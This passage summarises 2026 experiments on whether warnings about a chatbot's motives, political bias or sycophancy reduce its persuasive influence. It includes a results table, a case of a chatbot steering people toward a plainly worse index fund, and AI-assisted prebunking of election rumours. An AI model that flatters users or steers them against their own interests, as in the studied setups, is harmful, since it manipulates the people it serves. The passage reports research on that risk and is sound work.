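In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how political distrust affects AI persuasion. They had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version of the message added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside a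 politician from that party.

| Notice before the conversation | Experiment | Change in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | none detected |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | about −50% |
| AI may have motives to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | −46% (−58 to −33) |
| AI may be biased, in no particular direction | DiGiuseppe and Robison | none detected |
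| AI's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% (−35 to −9) |
| The same, plus Altman's ties to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% (−40 to −16) |

People seem to resist persuasion when they learn that the persuader has a motive or a hostile bias. Learning that they are talking to a machine makes no difference, probably because they already know. At least 98% of participants in the British experiment realized they had talked to an AI even without a label. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with AI, but not what the AI is meant to achieve.

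People who resisted the chatbot still kept talking to it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. In the British experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also wrote slightly more than the control group. But they had to complete at least two rounds, and in ordinary life a warning might stop people from starting a conversation at all.

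Warnings do not always reduce an AI's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about AI that flatters and agrees with its users. Detailed warnings changed what people thought of the AI but did not reliably make them less likely to follow its advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of them plainly worse. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

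One possible explanation is that distrust helps people keep an opinion they already hold, but helps less when they have none or the AI agrees with them. The evidence is mixed, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked better on people who had initially opposed the policy.

The experiments probably overstate the effect a warning would have in ordinary life, because participants read it just before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this effect may weaken as people get used to the warning. Someone also has to provide the warning, and a persuader has little reason to, especially since disclosure made participants think worse of the campaign as well. Even when warnings work, at least half of the persuasive effect remains.

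Distrust can also make people reject accurate information. In the economics experiment, ChatGPT was told not to invent evidence, but the stronger warning still reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. A politician could use the same kind of warning to discredit a chatbot that was right. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, but they didn't test whether their warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

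Defenders can use AI as well. Around the 2024 American election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave registered voters AI-written material that prepared them for false rumours about elections, as an article or in a conversation with a chatbot. The material reduced their confidence in the rumours. This approach works best against falsehoods that defenders can anticipate, and is less useful against a one-sided case a chatbot builds from accurate facts.
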